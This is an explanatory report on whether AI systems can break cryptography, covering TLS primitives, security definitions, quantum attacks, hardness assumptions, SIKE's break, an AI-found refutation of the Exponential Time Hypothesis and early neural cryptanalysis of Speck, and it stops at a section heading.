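# Can AI break cryptography? Cryptanalytic capability and its place in threat models

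## What it means to break a cryptosystem

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep data secret, reveal tampering and prove who sent a message. Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat those methods faster than their designers intended. Until recently a small community of human specialists did nearly all of it. In 2026 AI systems began to contribute, with attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher. In late November a rumour spread that an AI company had broken RSA, one of the schemes behind secure websites, but as of early December 2026 nobody has published a break of RSA at its usual key size, of the standard elliptic curves, or of the newer schemes meant to withstand quantum computers.

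Discussing whether AI could produce such a break is hard without some vocabulary, because cryptographers use "break" for results whose consequences range from none to very serious.

### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server don't yet share a secret, and their messages will cross networks that strangers run. TLS, the protocol behind the lock icon in the address bar, has to give them a shared secret key, evidence that the server belongs to the bank, and a fast way to encrypt the messages that follow. TLS uses a different primitive, or basic cryptographic building block, for each job.

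The browser and server first need a shared key. Sending it openly would reveal it to every listener, so they use key agreement, a form of public-key cryptography that lets two parties who have never communicated before set up a private channel. Billions of people depend on a small set of such algorithms (LaMacchia, Campagna and Gropp, 2025, *The Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition*). *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains the classic version, Diffie–Hellman. Both sides start from a public value g. The browser picks a secret number s and sends g^s, and the server picks a secret number r and sends g^r. Each side raises what it received to the power of its own secret, so both get g^(rs). A listener sees g, g^s and g^r. The only known general way to compute the shared key from these is to work out s from g^s, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Modern versions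 do this arithmetic on the points of an elliptic curve, where the problem seems to be especially hard.

ML-KEM, the US post-quantum standard for key agreement, uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, instead of an elliptic curve. One side multiplies a public table of numbers A by a secret list s, adds small random errors and publishes the result. All arithmetic wraps round at 3,329, as hours do at twelve. School algebra would recover s if there were no errors, but the errors force the attacker to find a grid point close to a given point in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM also sends more data. By Patton and Schwabe's count, an exchange takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM-768, against 64 with X25519, the usual elliptic-curve method.

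Key agreement gives the browser a shared secret without establishing who else holds it. An interloper could agree one key with the browser and another with the bank, then read everything while passing messages between them. Digital signatures prevent this. The holder of a private key computes a value from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In the handshake specified in Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the server sends a certificate, in which a certification authority has signed the statement that this public key belongs to this bank. The server then signs the whole exchange so far with its private key, and finishes with a short checksum computed with the newly agreed key, which ties the bank's identity to that key.

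Many of those signatures rely on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. A small product like 3,233 is easy to factor into 53 and 61, but a 2,048-bit product has 617 digits. ECDSA signatures rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms over elliptic curves, and ML-DSA signatures on the difficulty of lattice problems. Nobody has proved that any of these problems takes too long to solve, so the belief that it does is called a hardness assumption.

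From here on, a symmetric cipher, usually AES, encrypts the data using the same key at both ends. AES mixes the data with the key in repeated rounds, ten for 128-bit keys. Its security doesn't rest on a single mathematical problem, and people trust it because decades have passed without anyone finding a practical attack.

*Top 1 Million Analysis* (Helme, 2026) found that 358,115 of the 819,002 sites that responded to a crawl in June 2026 agreed keys with a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to defeat both. Elliptic-curve signing keys, used by 340,498 sites, had overtaken RSA keys, used by 306,042.

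RSA does less in this visit than most news reports suggest. TLS 1.3 dropped the older mode in which the browser sent a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. Someone who learned to factor RSA keys tomorrow could impersonate the bank from then on, but could not decrypt a session recorded today, because RSA was not used to send the session's key. *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (Mediasat, 2026) describes fast factoring as a way to get at the communications that RSA keys protect. That description fits those older connections and data encrypted directly with RSA.

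### What the attacker may do, and what counts as winning

Cryptographers define security as a game. A challenger holds the secrets, the attacker may ask it certain questions, and the rules specify what the attacker must produce to win.

The weakest attacker sees only ciphertext, such as recorded encrypted traffic. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can also have messages of their choice encrypted. With public-key encryption, everyone can do this because the encryption key is public. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and see what they decrypt to. Real servers can partly allow this. For example, a server that returns one error for a badly formed message and another for a wrong password reveals something about the decryption.

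An attacker's most ambitious goal is to recover the key, which makes the other attacks possible. A lesser goal is to forge a signature, which means producing a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. The least ambitious goal is to tell which of two messages was encrypted. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, the challenger encrypts one at random, and the attacker must say which. Guessing succeeds half the time, so a scheme fails if anyone can do noticeably better.

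RSA as textbooks first present it, with no randomness mixed in, fails that last test. An attacker who knows that a message says either "approve" or "decline" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which result matches the ciphertext. He learns the message without learning the private key. Designers therefore usually require an encryption scheme for general use to prevent even the attacker with the most access from achieving the most modest goal. A news report that cryptographers have broken a scheme can be correct even if every key is still secret, because a scheme that loses its formal game counts as broken.

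Games also make attacks easy to check. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test AI models. A program holds the secrets, the model submits an attack script, and the script wins or loses against fresh keys. This works only for attacks that need little enough computation to run.

### Bits of security

A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n basic operations. Each added bit doubles the work. Suppose an attacker has a machine that does 10^18 operations a second, roughly the arithmetic speed of the largest supercomputers, and (generously) that testing one key takes one operation. Then 2^80 operations take two weeks, and 2^128 take about ten trillion years.

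Key length and bits of security are different quantities. They match for a good cipher, because no known attack is faster than trying every key. On a well-chosen elliptic curve, the best known attack takes about the square root of the number of points, so a 256-bit curve gives 128 bits of security. Factoring methods improve on blind search by much more, so RSA keys have to be far longer for the same security. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a table of equivalents, which Crypto++'s *Security Level* and Keylength's *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* reproduce. The last column of the table here adds the time an attack would take on the imaginary machine.

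| Bits of security | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time at 10^18 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 bits | 160 bits | 2 weeks |
| 112 | 2,048 bits | 224 bits | 165 million years |
| 128 | 3,072 bits | 256 bits | about 10 trillion years |
| 192 | 7,680 bits | 384 bits | about 2 × 10^32 years |

RSA-2048, still the most common RSA size on the web, is thus a step below the 128-bit security level that many cryptographers recommend. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, estimates that breaking it would take many trillions of years, which implies a much slower computer than the one above. Both times are too long for a practical attack, but they differ by a factor of at least ten thousand, so it helps to check which computer an estimate assumes.

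The count of operations also leaves out memory and data. The best attack on seven-round AES that Fluri and colleagues list takes about 2^99 operations, but it also needs 2^97 chosen messages and their encryptions, more data than all the world's computers hold.

A cryptosystem's security level is defined by the best *known* attack. Nobody has proved that RSA-2048 has 112 bits of security. That figure is based on the attacks found so far, so a better algorithm would immediately lower it for every machine that uses RSA.

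### What a quantum computer would change

Quantum computers would lower some of these figures drastically and others hardly at all. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that factors a number by finding how often a sequence repeats. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, which then repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half of four gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the repeating pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that grows only modestly with the number of digits. The same method recovers s from g^s, so it would break elliptic-curve cryptography as well as RSA.

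Quantum computers cannot yet break RSA-2048. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* reports that 15 is the largest number one has factored without cheating. But in June 2025 Craig Gidney cut the estimated requirement for breaking RSA-2048 from about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, to under one million through software improvements alone. Replacing key agreement is more urgent than replacing signatures, because an eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it once a capable machine exists, whereas a forged signature is useful only from then on. Over half of the human traffic that Cloudflare handles already has post-quantum encryption, and in *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* the company moved its target for a complete migration to 2029.

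Grover's algorithm is the relevant quantum attack on ciphers. It searches 2^n keys in about 2^(n/2) steps, which in theory halves the security of AES-128 to 64 bits. But the steps must run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines loses most of the speedup. A quantum computer running a million trial encryptions a second would need roughly half a million years to find the key. Cloudflare calls the attack impractical. NIST uses AES-128 as a benchmark for the new schemes, and requires the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break, by classical or quantum means, as an AES-128 key is to find by search.

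### Five grades of claim

Claims of a break come in five grades, and the evidence needed for each differs as much as the consequences do.

1. A better asymptotic growth rate: the attack's cost rises more slowly as keys get longer, which may mean nothing at the sizes in use. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, published on 30 November 2026, is an example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who assessed it, found that it would need more computation than known attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports.
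2. A lower concrete cost that is still infeasible: Fluri and colleagues give the case of a 2^90 attack on a scheme that claims 128 bits. On the machine above it would run for 39 years.
3. A practical attack on a weakened variant: five-round AES falls in about 2^16 operations, which any laptop does in an instant.
4. A practical attack at full size: SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key agreement, survived to the fourth round of NIST's selection before researchers broke it, in about an hour on a laptop according to QNu Labs, a security vendor.
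5. A deployed break: the makers of the Flame spyware, which came to light in 2012, exploited the weakness of the hash function MD5 to forge a Microsoft certificate.

Moving from one grade to the next can take decades, or never happen. An attack on a weakened variant can reveal little about the full cipher. Attacking five rounds of AES-128 takes 2^16 operations, six rounds takes 2^40, and seven takes about 2^99, while the full cipher has ten. A result can also fall short in two ways at once. In July 2026, AI found a way to speed up a known attack on AES, but that attack was infeasible and applied only to a seven-round version.

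News reports blur these grades partly because cryptographers call any attack a break if it needs fewer resources than the designers claimed, whether or not anyone could run it. Headline writers then write "crack", and the qualification appears only in the article. it-daily's *AI model cracks encryption schemes* concerned HAWK-256, which, as The Hacker News (2026) explained, is a challenge version that the designers supplied as a target, smaller than the versions they propose for use. Anthropic's announcement, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), stated that neither of its results affected any production system, but it presented the two together, and the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) warned readers that they were "very different in quality". Metz's otherwise careful account describes round-reduced AES as an algorithm still under development, when it is a cut-down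 study version of a cipher that most websites use.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces part of the RSA rumour to a 24 November blog comment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had heard that one or more AI laboratories were withholding a result, "Factoring in P". Four days later an app developer posted that a laboratory had reportedly cracked 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same.

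An algorithm could put factoring in P and still be too slow to threaten a bank. "In P" means solvable in polynomial time, so the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the key length. If the power were 3, a 2,048-bit key would take 2^33 steps, a few seconds on a laptop. If it were 11, the same key would take 2^121 steps, more than existing attacks need. Knodel makes the same point about the larger question of whether P equals NP, which asks whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. Even if the answer were yes, it would leave open how efficiently anyone could solve them.

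### Threat models, and systems that fail with sound cryptography

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Rescorla's specification of TLS is explicit about much of this. The attacker has complete control of the network and can read, drop, alter and inject messages. The protocol should still keep the data confidential and intact and authenticate the server, but it doesn't hide how much data passes. It protects data only between the two endpoints, so it doesn't defend against malicious software on a user's laptop or a thief who has copied the server's private key. Any such model also limits the attacker's computing power, though this limit is often unstated. For example, the attacker can't factor a 617-digit number.

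Most ways a system can fail never test that limit. Mediasat reports that in October 2026 the makers of most major browsers blocked eight certificates from eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, because their keys were weak. That required no new mathematics. TLS lets two parties start from a secret they already share, and Rescorla warns that if this secret is an ordinary password, an attacker who has watched the handshake can try likely passwords until one fits, however strong AES is.

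After a failure of this kind, somebody replaces a key or repairs a program, and other systems built on the same primitive keep working. But a broken primitive, as Fluri and colleagues stress, compromises every system built on it at once and may expose messages sent years earlier. Its replacement has to reach hardware and software that take years to change. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan and a member of CIRG, told Metz that an attack on RSA-2048 that ran on existing machines would be "very, very serious".

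Engineers can limit the damage from even a complete break by using two algorithms together. The 358,115 sites in Helme's crawl that combine X25519 with ML-KEM would keep their sessions secret if either one failed. If ML-KEM were completely broken, the sites would be as secure as they were with X25519 alone, which is vulnerable to a future quantum computer but to little else.

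## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee against a stronger attacker

Mathematicians can't rule out that X25519 and ML-KEM will both be broken, because nobody has proved that the problem underlying either scheme is hard. People draw opposite conclusions about AI from this, and each of the two usual arguments relies on a premise nobody can yet check.

The argument that a sufficiently intelligent system could break public-key cryptography goes like this:

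1. *Nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard.* This is true, and a proof seems a long way off.
2. *Experts have overlooked fast attacks before.* This is also true. SIKE is the clearest recent case.
3. *A more intelligent system would find attacks that experts overlooked.* There is some evidence for this. In 2026 an AI system found an attack on HAWK that specialists had missed, though Anthropic describes the attack as still exponential, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security.
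4. *A fast attack on the schemes in use exists.* Nobody knows. No amount of intelligence will find an algorithm that doesn't exist, so the conclusion doesn't follow without this premise, and people who make the argument often leave it out.

The opposite argument is that intelligence can't help against a hard problem:

1. *Breaking keys of a given size takes some minimum amount of computation.* This is true.
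2. *Intelligence can't lower that minimum.* This is true as well. If every method takes 2^128 operations, a genius needs 2^128 operations.
3. *For the schemes in use, the minimum is more than any computer can do.* This is the hardness assumption itself. The best known attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than that attack's cost. It could be far lower.
4. *The attacker has to solve the problem.* This is often false, since a thief who copies the private key doesn't need to factor anything.

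The cryptographer Bas Westerbaan wrote in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), a thread on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, pqc-forum, that designers had misjudged the effort of an attack in the past because they didn't know of certain algorithms. But he added that a much faster method may not exist, in which case even future AI would make no difference. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether fast algorithms exist for a handful of problems. If they do, intelligence affects how soon somebody finds them.

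### Why no public-key scheme has a proof of security

Factoring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, because anyone can multiply two primes and compare the result with the public key. If P = NP, a computer could also factor in polynomial time.

If P = NP, an attacker could find an RSA private key by repeatedly asking whether the public number has a prime factor below some midpoint, halving the range each time. Each is a yes-or-no question with an easily checked answer, so the attacker could answer it in polynomial time, and about 1,024 of them locate the smaller prime of a 2,048-bit key. A proof that RSA has no polynomial-time attack would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which has been an open problem since 1971. The same reasoning applies to every other public-key scheme, because an attacker can always test a guessed private key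 against the public one. A proof about 2,048-bit keys alone wouldn't settle P versus NP, which concerns how running time grows with input size, but nobody knows how to prove a useful statement of that kind either.

A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't prove that RSA is secure. It would show that the hardest problems in NP have no fast solution, but factoring is probably not one of them. Even for those problems, it would show only that some instances are hard, while a cryptosystem needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to break.

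A proof that P = NP would not by itself give anyone a usable attack, since polynomial time can still be far too slow and the proof might not come with a practical algorithm. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that runs every possible program side by side, gives shorter programs more time, and checks each output. If any program factors in polynomial time, Levin's method does too, slower only by a fixed multiple. But that multiple is roughly 2^n, where n is the length of the fast program in bits. If the shortest fast program were 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, the multiple would be around 2^1000. So if a polynomial-time attack on RSA exists, Levin's method has been one since 1973, but it is far too slow to use.

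### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, and nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Only methods that need no hardness assumption |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but randomly chosen ones are easy | The same |
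| Pessiland | Random instances are hard, but nobody can create a hard one along with its solution | The same |
| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse | Ciphers and signatures, but no public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption works | Everything in the visit to the bank's website |

Minicrypt matters most for a discussion of AI, because it is the world we would live in if every public-key encryption scheme were broken but ciphers such as AES remained secure. The bank could still sign messages, because signatures need only a function that is hard to reverse. In the simplest version, the bank picks two secret numbers for each bit of a future message and publishes the function's output for both. To sign, it reveals the number in each pair that matches the message's bit. Each key can sign only one message, so designers combine many keys into a tree.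 NIST standardised a scheme of this type, SLH-DSA, in 2024.

The browser and the bank could no longer agree on a secret over an open line. They would need to share one in advance, perhaps on a card sent by post. Ralph Merkle's puzzles, devised in 1974, would offer partial relief. They let two strangers agree on a key with some amount of work, while an eavesdropper must do about the square of that amount to find it. Two parties who each spent 2^40 operations could force an attacker to spend 2^80, which is a poor margin for loading a web page.

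There is good evidence that public-key encryption, which exists in Cryptomania but not in Minicrypt, needs some structure beyond a hard-to-reverse function. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that nobody can build secure key agreement from such a function by treating it as a sealed box, which is how cryptographers build most other things from it.

All five worlds describe what is possible in principle. We could live in Cryptomania even if RSA, elliptic-curve and lattice schemes were all broken, as long as some other public-key scheme remained secure.

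### What a security reduction proves

When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they usually mean that it has a security reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard.

Anyone who can decrypt messages in Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme can also factor its public key. The key is a product of two primes, as in RSA, and encryption squares the message and keeps the remainder after division by the key. Suppose a machine can reverse this by finding square roots, and the public key is 77. If you choose 10 at random and square it, the remainder is 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine receives only the 23, so its answer can't depend on which of the four you chose. If it returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, and the largest number that divides both 35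 and 77 is 7, which is a factor of the key. The machine's answer reveals a factor half the time, so a few attempts are enough. Nobody has found a similar reduction for RSA, so it might be possible to read RSA messages without being able to factor.

A reduction rules out flaws in how a scheme uses its hard problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is hard. An AI system that found a fast factoring algorithm would break Rabin's scheme, even though the proof would still be correct.

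Reductions also differ in how much security they lose. In a tight reduction, solving the hard problem takes about as much work as attacking the scheme. If the reduction multiplies the work by 2^40, a problem that takes 2^128 operations to solve guarantees only 2^88 for the scheme. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that the official documentation for Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM, opens by basing Kyber's security on a lattice problem, but on page 19 describes the theorem connecting the two as a "non-tight reduction". The theorem therefore guarantees less at real key sizes than the opening claim suggests, though this isn't an attack on ML-KEM.

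Some reductions address the worry that a problem might be hard only in rare cases. For discrete logarithms on a given curve, an attacker who wants to find s from g^s can multiply it by g^r for a random r, which gives a completely random instance. Anyone who can solve random instances can then find s + r, and subtracting r gives s. So on any one curve, either nearly all secrets are safe or none are.

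In 1996, Miklós Ajtai showed how to generate random lattice problems so that anyone who can solve them can also find fairly short vectors in *every* lattice of a related size, including the hardest ones. Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for the problem of recovering a secret from equations with small errors, using a quantum algorithm to convert between the problems. Later researchers extended this to structured lattices like those behind ML-KEM. These theorems are an advantage over factoring, which has no comparable result, because they rule out the random instances being an unusually easy family. But they assume that the worst lattices are hard, and the conversion weakens the guarantee so much that designers instead choose ML-KEM's key sizes based on how much computation known attacks require.

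### Guarantees that need no hardness assumption

There are a few things that mathematicians have proved outright. Each comes with conditions that limit its use.

Victor Shoup's 1997 generic-group bound applies to attackers on the discrete logarithm problem who can combine group elements and test whether two are equal, but can't exploit how the elements are written down. Everything such an attacker computes has the form g^(as + b), where s is the secret and the attacker knows a and b. The attacker learns little about s until two of these expressions with different a and b are equal, which lets it solve for s. Any given pair is equal for at most one value of s. After m steps there are about m²/2 pairs, so on a curve with 2^256 points any attacker of this kind, however intelligent, needs about 2^128 steps for an even chance of finding s.

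A real attacker can exploit how the elements are written. This makes discrete logarithms much easier to compute when the elements are whole numbers instead of curve points. It also works on some elliptic curves. In the late 1990s, several mathematicians showed that if a curve has exactly as many points as its underlying number system has elements, anyone can use the points' coordinates to compute discrete logarithms almost instantly. Standard curves avoid this case. Nobody has published a classical method that does substantially better than Shoup's bound on well-chosen curves, but his theorem doesn't rule one out. It also doesn't apply to Shor's quantum algorithm.

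To encrypt the word SELL with a one-time pad, a broker numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds a random key letter to each letter of the message, wrapping round after Z. With the key DVIQ, SELL becomes VZTB. An eavesdropper who tries every key will find that DVIQ gives SELL, but also that OLIY gives HOLD and that every other four-letter string has exactly one key that produces it. All 456,976 keys were equally likely, so the ciphertext gives her no reason to prefer one message over another, however intelligent she is. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s.

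A one-time pad's key has to be truly random, as long as the message, secret, and never reused. If a sender uses one key twice, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key. Soviet agencies reused pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. The pad also doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who guesses that the message is SELL can shift the letters of the ciphertext so that it decrypts to HOLD, without knowing the key. Above all, the two parties need a safe way to share a key as long as all the data they will ever send, so the pad can't replace public-key cryptography for strangers on the internet.

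Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir described in 1979, splits a secret so that, for example, any two of three people can recover it but one alone learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11. A line starts at height 7 at position 0 and rises by a randomly chosen slope, here 5. Its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 6 and 0, and each person gets one of these as a share. Two people can reconstruct the line and trace it back to 7. Someone who knows only the height at position 1 can draw a line from it to any starting value, so all eleven possible secrets remain equally likely. Larger thresholds use curves instead of lines. The guarantee ends if a thief collects enough shares or breaks into the machine where people combine them.

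Physical limits make it impractical to try all 2^256 keys of AES-256, though an attacker could do so in theory. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends on the temperature. If a computer as cold as empty space erased one bit for each key it tried, the search would take about 3 × 10^54 joules, roughly what 25 billion Suns emit over their lifetimes. A computer that never erases anything could avoid this limit, and quantum computers mostly work that way. But a quantum search using Grover's algorithm would need about 2^128 sequential steps, which would take around 10^22 years at a billion steps a second.

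This argument is weaker for shorter keys. By the same calculation, trying 2^128 keys would take as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in about a hundred days. AES-128 is safe from exhaustive search in practice because real machines use vastly more energy per key, not because of Landauer's limit. Limits on exhaustive search also don't apply to an attacker who finds a way to skip most of the keys.

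### What SIKE's record was worth

Without a proof, confidence in a scheme comes mostly from failed attempts to break it. SIKE shows that this confidence can be misplaced. David Jao and Luca De Feo published its underlying method in 2011. SIKE entered NIST's competition in 2017, and NIST advanced it to the fourth round in July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had recovered a key at the smallest proposed size in about an hour on one processor core.

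The secret in SIKE was a map between two elliptic curves. To let two parties agree on a key, the scheme also published where the map sent certain points. Most cryptanalysts tried to find the map from the curves alone, and estimated SIKE's security from that. Castryck and Decru's attack used the extra points. Its main mathematical ingredient was a theorem from another area of geometry, which Ernst Kani had proved in 1997, before SIKE existed. Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017, when he used the extra points to attack unusual versions of the method, though not SIKE itself.

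I read this as evidence that a record of failed attacks is a much weaker guide to untried approaches than to the ones people tried.

SIKE's 11 years of review gave little assurance because few reviewers combined the two ideas needed to break it. RSA has been studied since 1977, and by many more people. Factoring methods up to the number field sieve, the best one known, have forced RSA keys to grow but haven't made factoring easy. That is better evidence than SIKE had, but it still only shows that the people who looked for an efficient attack didn't find one, and a searcher with different strengths could get further.

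### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems overturned a belief about 3-SAT that had an even more impressive list of supporters. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set on or off to satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on or switch 7 is off". Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) describe the underlying question as how far anyone can beat exhaustive search. A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that exhaustive search is nearly the best possible method for longer rules. *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), a survey from January, called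 that version "well-accepted".

OpenAI posted the primary source for the refutation, its preprint *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, on 17 October and revised it on 25 October. The preprint's main theorem gives an algorithm that counts the valid settings in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no fixed c works. Anthropic released its own paper with the same bound on 26 October.

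*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. Three switches must satisfy the rules "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", and five of the eight settings do. Both rules involve switch 2, so you can't count the valid settings for each rule separately. The example then adds a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule with switch 3, and the count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts, with 3 × 1 = 3 valid settings. You can then use the line's height of 3 and slope of −2 at that point to trace it back to 5 at T = 0. Shareholders in Shamir's scheme recover their secret in much the same way. The hard part for large puzzles is making them split at enough dial positions while keeping the computation needed to find the slopes manageable.

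Specialists have examined the result in several ways, but there is no official verdict yet. OpenAI checked a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are leading an independent review. They asked people not to treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. He also listed two simpler follow-up proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main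 ideas to themselves. With this many checks and proofs supporting the refutation, it looks very unlikely that an error will save the hypothesis.

The algorithm is useless for solving any actual puzzle. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that both companies state in their papers that their algorithms are not meant to be run. OpenAI's theorem leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. Dias and Lima calculate that if it were 3, the general bound would beat trying every setting only above about 10^126 switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's sharper proof for puzzles with few rules per switch, and found that its guarantee helps only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

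The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help against ciphers either. To attack AES-128 with it, you would write the cipher as a 3-SAT problem with a variable for each key bit and each intermediate bit, which takes thousands of variables. With 10,000 variables and a constant of 1, OpenAI's better bound comes to about 2^3,300 operations, against 2^128 for trying every key. Fortnow likewise argues that converting other NP problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help. Factoring methods already beat exhaustive search by much more than this algorithm does.

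P = NP is also still a long way off. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that an older and weaker conjecture, from 1990, still stands. It holds that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from n to n^0.99, or to any other fixed power below 1. Even if that conjecture were false, the best possible exponent might still be, say, the square root of n. Further improvements would have to reduce it to a power of log n, and then to a multiple of log n, before the algorithm ran in polynomial time.

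Impagliazzo told AFP that the result isn't a security threat but that future extensions might require stronger encryption (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Some extensions have already appeared. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's work. For now the refutation matters more as evidence about AI systems than about any cipher, since AI found an algorithm that specialists had missed for 27 years.

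### Are public-key schemes more exposed than ciphers?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in Cryptography Engineering that AI threatens public-key schemes more than symmetric ciphers. The designer of a symmetric cipher can make the scrambling as messy as possible, and can add rounds if in doubt. A public-key scheme needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without the private key, and people have found only a handful of mathematical problems that allow this. Green thinks too few people have studied these problems, even in the case of RSA, for us to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

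Impagliazzo and Rudich's result suggests that key agreement needs mathematical structure and can't be built from an unstructured function alone. Attackers can exploit that structure. Shor's algorithm uses the repeating patterns in RSA and elliptic curves to break them completely, while Grover's algorithm, which uses no structure, only speeds up the search for an AES key. SIKE was broken because of the extra information it had to publish to make key agreement work.

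But the argument applies much better to public-key encryption and key agreement than to signatures, since SLH-DSA needs only a hash function. Messiness doesn't guarantee security either. MD5 was deliberately messy and was still broken, and ciphers have no counterpart to Ajtai's and Regev's theorems. Some structured problems have also resisted attack very well. Cryptographers proposed elliptic curves in 1985, and the best published classical attack on a well-chosen curve is still the square-root attack.

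Green's claim that few people have studied these problems is harder to test, because nobody has a good measure of how much effort is enough. The two AI attacks of July 2026 fit his view. One roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a structured public-key scheme, and the other improved a 2013 attack on seven-round AES by a modest constant factor. But two results are a small sample, and HAWK had received far less scrutiny than AES.

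## Controlled tests of AI systems as cryptanalysts

Unlike a single success such as the attack on HAWK, controlled tests show how often AI systems try and fail, because the experimenters choose the targets beforehand and a program checks whether each attack worked. Researchers have run such tests since 2019, first with neural networks trained for one narrow job and more recently with general language models that write their own attack programs.

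### A neural network that recognises Speck

In 2019 the cryptographer Aron Gohr trained a neural network to tell the output of the cipher Speck32/64 from random data. Speck32/64 is a small cipher from the US National Security Agency that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds.

If you use the same secret key to encrypt two messages that differ in one particular bit, a perfect cipher would make the outputs look unrelated. After only a few rounds of Speck, though, some differences between the outputs are more common than others, and cryptographers have exploited biases of this kind since around 1990. Gohr trained the network on ten million pairs of outputs, about half from messages that differed in the chosen bit and the rest from unrelated messages, to guess which kind each pair was. It was right about 93% of the time after five rounds of Speck and 62% after seven, but barely better than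 chance after eight.

The conventional method is to calculate how often every possible difference appears, then look up each pair in the resulting table. The table's accuracy was 91% at five rounds and 59% at seven. The network narrowly beat it because it received both outputs, not just the difference between them. In 2021 Adrien Benamira and colleagues worked out which extra regularities the network was using, then built a distinguisher that did about as well without a neural network.

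Gohr also used the network to recover keys. The attacker guesses the key material for the last round, undoes that round, and runs the network on the result. A wrong guess scrambles the data further, so the right guess tends to score highest. Against 11 rounds, this took about 2^38 operations, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack that used a similar amount of data. This improved on human methods, but only against half the cipher. The best conventional attack that Fluri and colleagues list covers 14 of the 22 rounds but takes about 2^61 operations.

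### Transformers against lattice secrets

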